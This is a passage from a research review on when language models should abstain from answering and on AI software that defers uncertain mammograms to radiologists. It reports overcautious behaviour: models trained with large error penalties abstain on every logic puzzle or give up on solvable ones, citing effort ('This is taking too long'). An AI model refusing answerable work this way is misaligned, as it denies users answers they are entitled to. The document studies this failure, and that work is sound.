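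| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning training | 73% | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning training | 68% | 41% | 68% | 0% |
| Always blames the question | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are fairly good at recognising faulty questions but poor at recognising their own limits. The last row casts doubt on the first conclusion, because most models score only a few points above 67% on faulty factual questions, and a model can score 67% without any insight. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed its failure on a mathematical problem to its own limits.

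One factual question asked which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it often called the question vague. A system that acted on this label would ask the user to clarify a clear question. Models also made the opposite mistake with a problem about chocolate makers that left out a production rate. They introduced symbols for the missing quantities, then gave their own inability as the reason they couldn't find the values.

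Asking for a reason did not harm the models' decisions to abstain. On one of the factual datasets, the two models examined declined about as many questions when they had to give a reason as when they could just say "I don't know".

Training also helped. Ren and colleagues made some mathematical problems unanswerable by removing a condition, and made others too hard for the model. They rewarded right answers and right reasons, and penalised most other replies. Qwen3-8B's F1 for recognising its own limits rose from 19% to 61% in mathematics, and from 36% to 54% on factual questions, which it was not trained on. Accuracy stayed about the same.

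These results seem to justify separate states for "ask the user" and "use a tool" for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 in mathematics, provided both kinds of case are common. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the distinction would mostly be misleading. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to test them on the mix of questions their users ask. Ren and colleagues also exclude cases where both causes apply, such as when a model lacks the knowledge to detect that a question is faulty.

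False premises are especially hard to detect from confidence. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small models on real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers distinguished these questions from the rest with an AUROC of only 49% to 58%. Classifiers using the models' activations reached 69% to 73%.

Wagner then prompted Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It flagged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. One response, for example, stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. When Wagner used this prompt only for the questions that the activation classifier ranked as most suspicious, the model flagged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, so adding the classifier separated the two better than the prompt alone.

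One undecided state can be enough even when a system uses two measurements. In another test, Wagner set limits on how many unanswerable questions Llama could answer and how many wrong answers it could give. Llama would have answered 16 of the test questions correctly. A threshold on confidence alone let through 5 of these, separate thresholds for confidence and answerability let through 12, and a single score combining both measurements let through 13. One number was therefore enough to decide whether to answer. But a system that should correct a false premise in one case and search for a missing fact in another has to keep the two measurements separate.

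## Whether language models can be made to abstain well

A developer can tell the model in the prompt when to abstain, train it to abstain, or let it answer everything and withhold low-confidence answers afterwards. To work well, any of these methods has to withhold mostly wrong answers, and withhold more when errors are more serious. That is much harder than getting a model to abstain often, which one sentence in the prompt can do.

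### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in every test question, so that a model can work out when a guess is worthwhile. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models in the prompt that abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error.

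All but one of the models abstained more as the credit rose. The table gives their average scores when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1 point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

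Stating the rule helped all four models, and they abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model had a negative score, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

For the last column, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This check improved the scores at every penalty. But without a stated rule, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have rejected it.

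Models can also follow an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini leaves most SimpleQA questions unanswered by default, but it left just 1.5% unanswered when the prompt specified that only right answers would earn credit.

Earlier models reacted much less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions that listed "I don't know" as an option, no model chose it at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. They abstained more on GPQA's science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% at a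 penalty of 100.

### One sentence that produces abstention

Moon tested whether a rise in abstention means a model is following the rule. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training, and a rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half the tests, Moon added a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the models' average abstention rate on 500 trivia questions.

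| Threshold stated in the prompt | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

Adding the line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point when the line was present and lowered it by 5.5 points when it was absent. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Abstention was 9% with a 75% threshold and a request for brevity, and 55% with permission to abstain but no threshold.

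With the added line, the models abstained far too often for a threshold of 50%. They answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. When Moon instead withheld answers based on the models' corrected P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, the same models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. If a right answer gains one point and an error loses one, this method scores about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the added line.

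Moon found signs that the models weren't following the rule. Underestimating their own chances of being right could explain why they abstained this much. But without the added line, they also declined some questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one, which no consistent estimate of their chances can justify. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version.

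The other sign comes from a test in which Moon gave the models the missing estimate. Each model was shown its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold, and was asked whether to give the answer. If the probability is 80%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the small models averaged 0.04.

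Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points. They could apply the rule to a probability given in the prompt, but they did not apply it to their own uncertainty.

### Why the experiments disagree

Model size explains part of the difference between these results, since Kalai and colleagues used some of the strongest models of their time and Moon used small ones. But size can't explain all of it, because the same model, GPT-4o, abstained more as the stated threshold rose in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, while no penalty changed its behavior on Mohamadi and colleagues' medical questions.

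In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the payoffs one at a time for GPT-5 mini on PopQA questions. Whenever the model abstained, they then made it guess to see whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer. The table's second column is calculated from the payoffs.

| Payoff for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Wrong among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
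|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 42% | 48% | 90% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1% | 45% | 40% | 94% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99% | 43% | 47% | 91% |
| 1, −1, 40 | never | 29% | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini, though it should have made the model far more cautious. Raising the reward for "I don't know" a hundredfold had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions when, at those payoffs, it should have answered none. GPT-5 mini seems to respond to being offered a reward for abstaining without calculating what the payoffs imply.

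This fits Mohamadi and colleagues' results, since their prompts gave no reward for abstaining and varied only the penalty. Kalai and colleagues varied the reward, and their prompt also stated the threshold, so the models didn't have to derive it. They report that a version with penalties performed similarly in a small test, but their example of such a prompt states the threshold too. Moon's small models were also given the threshold and still didn't use it. Moon suggests that these models may respond to the presence of a reward for abstaining but not to its size.

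None of these experiments varied the model, the wording and question difficulty independently. Most plausibly, strong models can partly follow an explicit threshold, few models can work one out from a penalty, and small models mostly react to whether the prompt mentions abstaining.

Telling a model that it may abstain can make it decline almost every question. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 3 8B just 0.2%. Their own prompt, I-CALM, adds three things: a request for the model's confidence, the payoffs in the first row of the table, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With it, Llama answered 45% of the questions. The request for confidence did most to prevent excessive abstention. When the researchers removed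 it, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

The I-CALM prompt doesn't clearly beat a simple threshold on a model's stated confidence. When both methods answered the same share of questions, Llama's answers were wrong 52% of the time with I-CALM and 57% with the threshold, but GPT-5 mini's were wrong 36% and 32% of the time, respectively. Under the prompt's own payoffs, GPT-5 mini averages about 0.34 points per question across answers and abstentions, less than the 0.4 it would get by always saying "I don't know".

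### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a prompt can't undo thousands of training steps that rewarded any answer over none. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward instead. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Reinforced Hesitation gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses. Chow's threshold is therefore λ/(1 + λ).

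Mohamadi and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested each copy on 2,538 other problems.

| Penalty λ in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
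| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Compared with ordinary training, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers removed almost half of them and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. But raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers and 19 points of right ones, or nearly eight right answers lost for every error avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error really does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same 2,538 problems to choose the best version of the model from each training run and to measure the results.

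A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also trained on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. It abstained mostly on the harder puzzles, although nothing in the prompt marked them as hard.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns nothing. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 could have earned an average of 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, so a developer who faces a penalty of 20 would have done better to train with 10.

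The failure happens because the model makes many errors early in training, so a large penalty quickly makes abstention the highest-scoring response. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all attempts score 0, none is better than average, and the model never learns that it could have answered. The run with a penalty of 10 came close to this. The model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but the rate was back to 10% by step 300. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which models trained to abstain drifted into a narrow, cautious range, and an analysis by Che and colleagues that also traces this to a vanishing training signal.

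Even successful training can make a model give up on questions it could answer. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 72% of attempts at one puzzle that the unpenalised model solved every time. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers read, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long". Only 14% came after the reasoning reached a contradiction or another dead end.

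### A trained model for every penalty

Reinforced Hesitation produces a separate model for each penalty. A hospital and a homework helper would need different models, and a change in the stakes would require new training. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model on all five penalties, with the current penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rose with the penalty by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. Whatever the stated penalty, it behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

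Moon found a similar problem with OLMo 3 7B after training it to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training and where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

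This training was fragile. When Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, coverage at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 93%, and training on four thresholds didn't prevent it. A user could easily write such a sentence without meaning to make the model abstain less.

The results don't rule out training a single model to follow any stated threshold, because both experiments used small models and modest amounts of training. Qwen2.5-7B also did better with Moon's method than OLMo 3 did. But so far, the dependable way to train for different levels of caution is to use several models.

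### Cascades

Mohamadi and colleagues arrange several models in a *cascade*. The question goes first to the most cautious model, which was trained with a penalty of 10. If that model answers, the system returns its answer. If it abstains, the question passes to the next most cautious model, trained with a penalty of 5, and so on through the models trained with penalties of 2, 1 and 0.

The table shows what happens on MATH when the cascade stops at different points.

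| Models in the cascade, by penalty | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Models asked per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 |

The full cascade got 1.5 percentage points more questions right than the unpenalised model alone. Asking that model each question 16 times and taking the most common answer did slightly better than the cascade, with 91.1% right and 8.9% wrong, but needed ten times as many requests.

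The abstentions in the cascade picked out hard problems well. Four models in a row left 4.6% of the problems unanswered. When the unpenalised model answered these in the last step, it got about two thirds of them wrong, compared with 11% of all problems. A person or a stronger model would have been a better next step at that point than another model of the same size.

A cascade that stops after four models matches the unpenalised model's right answers with far fewer errors. Most of this gain comes from the model trained with a penalty of 1, which gets 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong on its own. Putting the three more cautious models in front of it raises right answers by 0.9 percentage points and wrong answers by 0.6, and takes 50% more requests. The full set is more useful to a developer who wants to judge an answer's reliability by which model gave it, because answers from the most cautious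 model are right 96% of the time.

A system can also ask the same model again whenever it abstains, since random token sampling may lead to a different line of reasoning. Repeating the question until the model answers removes part of the caution added by training. On the logic puzzles, up to 64 attempts raised the penalty-1 model's right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and its wrong answers from about 3% to 7%.

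### A threshold outside the model

Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their models, which were trained to abstain, with an external threshold. They trained another copy of the model by Damani and colleagues' method, which rewards it for stating its confidence accurately, and withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The two approaches performed about equally at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to just under 3% of the problems, but the copy trained to abstain got 62.9% right, compared with 42.7% for the copy with the threshold.

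Part of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. The theoretical threshold for a penalty of 10 is 91%, which is right only if the stated confidence is accurate. According to the published figures, a threshold of 83% would have scored higher at the same penalty, with 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong. That would have cut the lead of the model trained to abstain from about 18 points per 100 problems to 12. A developer who used graded examples to choose the threshold would probably have found the better value.

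Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the value of training a model to abstain. They point out that such training changes two things at once, because the model may get better at answering as well as at choosing what to withhold. To separate the two, they count the errors that remain:

errors left = errors before − net number of answers corrected − wrong answers withheld.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it had previously got wrong, and corrects a net three of its other answers. That leaves 13 errors among 70 answers, an error rate of 19%. If it had abstained on the same questions but corrected nothing, it would have made 16 errors, or 23%.

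The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, like Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 1. They used three open models and three sets of factual questions. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models left unanswered. A threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, did just as well. When it withheld the same number of answers, 84.6% of them were wrong. With a threshold on the average log probability of the answer's tokens, only 59.5% were wrong. TruthRL still had an advantage over the semantic entropy threshold because it had made the models better at answering.

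Zhang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly, and decided when to abstain by applying a threshold to the output of a separate probe that reads the model's activations. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods that train models to abstain. The lead over TruthRL came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, which is a reasoning model. TruthRL was slightly ahead on average for the other two.

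The external threshold has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage, or how often the model answers. Adjusting the threshold can set one model to any coverage, whereas retraining TruthRL with the reward for abstaining raised from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

The two comparisons are compatible because they used different confidence signals and different tasks. Mohamadi and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to the model's stated confidence on problems that need long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used stronger signals on factual recall, and set each threshold to match the other method's coverage on the test questions. Matching coverage this way shows how well a signal ranks answers, but not whether a developer could have picked the right threshold in advance.

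### Training a separate judge

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares all three approaches in one model, Qwen3-14B. It tests two versions of the external threshold. One uses the model's own P(True), calibrated on 500 questions, and the other uses a *selector*, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Both the thresholds and the selectors used TriviaQA for training and calibration, so neither had been fitted to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

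| Approach | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 28–46% | 22–31% | 10–23% | 49–59% |
| External threshold on P(True) | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| External threshold on the selector's score | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

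On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer 50% more questions than P(True) did, with a lower error rate. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers. The improvement appeared in all three training runs, and refitting P(True) with the same 8,000 graded answers didn't reproduce it.

Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt, but changes to its design helped in some runs and hurt in others. The comparison with the selector isn't quite fair to reinforcement learning, because the two methods used different data and amounts of training.

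On NQ-Open, every approach scored below a system that never answers. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 79% compared with 65% for P(True), but the same confidence score now meant a lower chance of being right. Strict grading made the result look somewhat worse than it was. A manual check of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, usually because their wording differed from the reference. With those grades corrected, the selector's overall score on NQ-Open was close to zero but still not clearly above it.

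Moon's correction fitted to TriviaQA failed on PopQA in the same way. At a threshold of 75%, the small models answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than they would have by never answering. With the correction fitted to PopQA, the threshold was too cautious on TriviaQA but did no harm. One would expect this if a correction learned on easier questions leaves models overconfident on harder ones.

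The correction also needs enough graded questions. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, a correction fitted to 100 graded questions did worse than never answering, while one fitted to 200 did better. Raising an external threshold guarantees that the system answers fewer questions, but not that the remaining answers are accurate enough.

### What developers aim for

Kalai and colleagues note that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could guess at 10% confidence or abstain at 90% and still be consistent with the ranking.

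OpenAI's models haven't consistently become more cautious since then. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge in April 2026. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon almost always abstains when it lacks the right answer, so a leading model can be far more cautious. But such rates measure a model's default behavior, not whether it becomes more cautious when a user explains that an error would have serious consequences.

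## Whether passing uncertain cases to people improves results

Some of the most thorough tests of deferral come from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is called double reading. They recall a woman for further tests if the images look suspicious, and can discuss doubtful cases in a consensus meeting. More than 99% of the women have no cancer, so software that could reliably pick out the clear cases would save a lot of work.

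### Simulations with old readings

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral on past mammograms from eight German screening sites. Their software scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). It classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and passes the rest to a radiologist. The researchers chose the thresholds on a separate set of examinations, aiming to find as many cancers as possible without causing more false alarms. For the examinations passed to a radiologist, the simulation used the decisions that radiologists had made at the time.

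CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, chooses which cases to defer by comparing the diagnostic software with the clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, trained it on the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. If the software would recall every woman with a certain score, deferring these cases to a clinician avoids recalling the healthy women whom the clinician would clear, but leaves undetected the cancers the clinician would miss. CoDoC defers if the benefit outweighs the harm, using a weight that the designers set. If the software would clear every woman with a certain score, deferring finds the cancers the clinician would catch but adds the clinician's false alarms.

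The right threshold depends on how well clinicians do on the cases they would receive, so CoDoC takes this into account. It also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helps when the data contain few cancers, because many pairs of thresholds then look equally good. With plenty of data, CoDoC and a simple search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results, but on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from, CoDoC did better than the search on new cases.

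The table shows the main results. "People alone" means one radiologist in the German simulation and double reading in the British one.

| | Germany: cancers found | Germany: healthy women cleared | UK: cancers found | UK: healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Software with deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 68.3% | 96.9% |

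In both simulations, the software alone did worse than people, but the combination did better than either. This is possible because the software made fewer errors than people on the cases it didn't pass to them. In Germany, it correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. In the UK, the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

The British and German percentages of cancers found aren't comparable, because the British data include cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening, whereas the German data include only cancers that screening had found. The German simulation therefore shows that a single radiologist would miss fewer of the cancers that double reading catches, but it doesn't show that the programme as a whole would find more.

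Deferral doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays used to decide who needed a laboratory test at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. They combined radiologists with each of five commercial AI systems. For three systems, CoDoC cleared between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, while finding about as many cases. It did not improve results for the two most accurate systems.

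The researchers tested whether a better deferral rule could have helped these two systems by letting CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and training it on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the software alone. The radiologists were less accurate than the software, and the score couldn't be used to find cases where they would do enough better to be worth consulting.

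### Why old readings aren't enough

The radiologists in these datasets made their decisions without the software. Radiologists using it might stop looking carefully at examinations marked "normal", or dismiss correct alerts. Leibig and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that radiologists would accept every confident output, including the wrong ones.

Deferral can also change the mix of cases that people see. A radiologist who used to read a few difficult images among many easy ones might now read mostly difficult ones. That could make the radiologist more attentive or more tired, and decisions made before the change can't show which.

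The true diagnosis may also be missing. A woman whom only the software would have flagged was not recalled at the time, so nobody knows what further tests would have found. Following women for years helps, as in the British data, but a cancer diagnosed three years later may not have been visible on the original image.

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the CoDoC research as "purely theoretical" and say it did not take place in real clinical settings. Testing how radiologists behave with the software requires giving it to them.

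### PRAIM: software in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which did this at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software was a later version of the one Leibig and colleagues had tested, and employees of its maker, Vara, took part in both studies.

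The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, marked 1.5% as suspicious enough for an alert, and left the remaining 42% or so unlabeled. The radiologist saw an alert only after judging the examination unsuspicious, and could then accept or reject the alert. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal, so the software's output was only advisory.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it. This created a bias, because radiologists could see the software's "normal" tags in the list of cases before opening one. Some read the tagged cases with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, the software had tagged 59% of the AI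 group as normal, compared with 53% of the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations whose "normal" tag and radiologists made them about equally likely to end up in either group. The table shows how much this changed the results per 1,000 women.

| | AI group, uncorrected | Control group, uncorrected | AI group, corrected | Control group, corrected |
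|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the correction, 17.6% more cancers were found in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Its recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The recall result depends heavily on the correction, since the uncorrected recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group. The tags can't explain the higher rate, because the AI group had more examinations tagged normal, and those rarely lead to a recall. The radiologists who used the software most presumably recalled more women even without it.

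The correction also treated all examinations without a "normal" tag alike. Among these, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have started with slightly more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the software. The difference in detection fell to 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

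Most of the extra cancers seem to come from the alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, while the corrected difference between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alert. Still, the software apparently helped most by alerting radiologists when it was confident that something was wrong, rather than by passing uncertain cases to them.

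More than half of the difference in detection came from *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread beyond where they started. These were detected at a rate of 1.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. Some would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

PRAIM didn't directly measure how much work the software saved. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. But they would probably have read the easy cases faster even without the software, and the study couldn't time the control group.

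Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Compared with the control group, there would have been 57% fewer readings and 15% fewer recalls, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal and found cancer in only 20 of them. But this calculation again relies on decisions radiologists made when they could still read those examinations, and they might read the remaining ones differently if the software cleared the easy cases itself.

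### MASAI: a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning women to two groups. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. One group had standard double reading. In the other, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as well as the 0.7% that the software failed to score.

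Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, reported on the first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. In that group, the score separated high and low risk well.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
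| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

This method sorts women by their risk of cancer rather than by how likely the software's best guess is to be wrong. Even among women with a score of 10, "no cancer" would have been right about 93% of the time, but a missed cancer is serious enough to justify a second reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within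 two years of the last one. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier images, and interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

| Outcome | AI group | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Invasive cancers found | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
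| In situ cancers found | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
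| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and had about the same number of false alarms. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists had worried that reading alone would make them send more cases to consensus meetings, but they sent a similar share in both groups.

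The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate was at most 20% higher with AI, but it didn't show that the software reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise at an advanced tumour stage (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences only descriptively.

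The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The trial calculated it as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. With equal numbers of interval cancers in both groups, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78.4%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on having fewer of them. Doctors may otherwise have found the remaining extra cancers in a later screening round, and finding them earlier could make treatment easier. Some may never have caused harm. Further screening rounds should help to separate these possibilities.

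### How much of the benefit comes from sorting

The reduction in work comes from the sorting. The AI group should have needed about 61,260 readings, counting two for each examination with a score of 10 or no score, one for each of the others, and two for each consensus meeting. The actual number was 61,248.

Sorting alone can't easily explain the extra cancers found. It removed the second radiologist for 92% of the women and left the rest with the two they would have had anyway. If the radiologists had read exactly as before, they would have found slightly fewer cancers.

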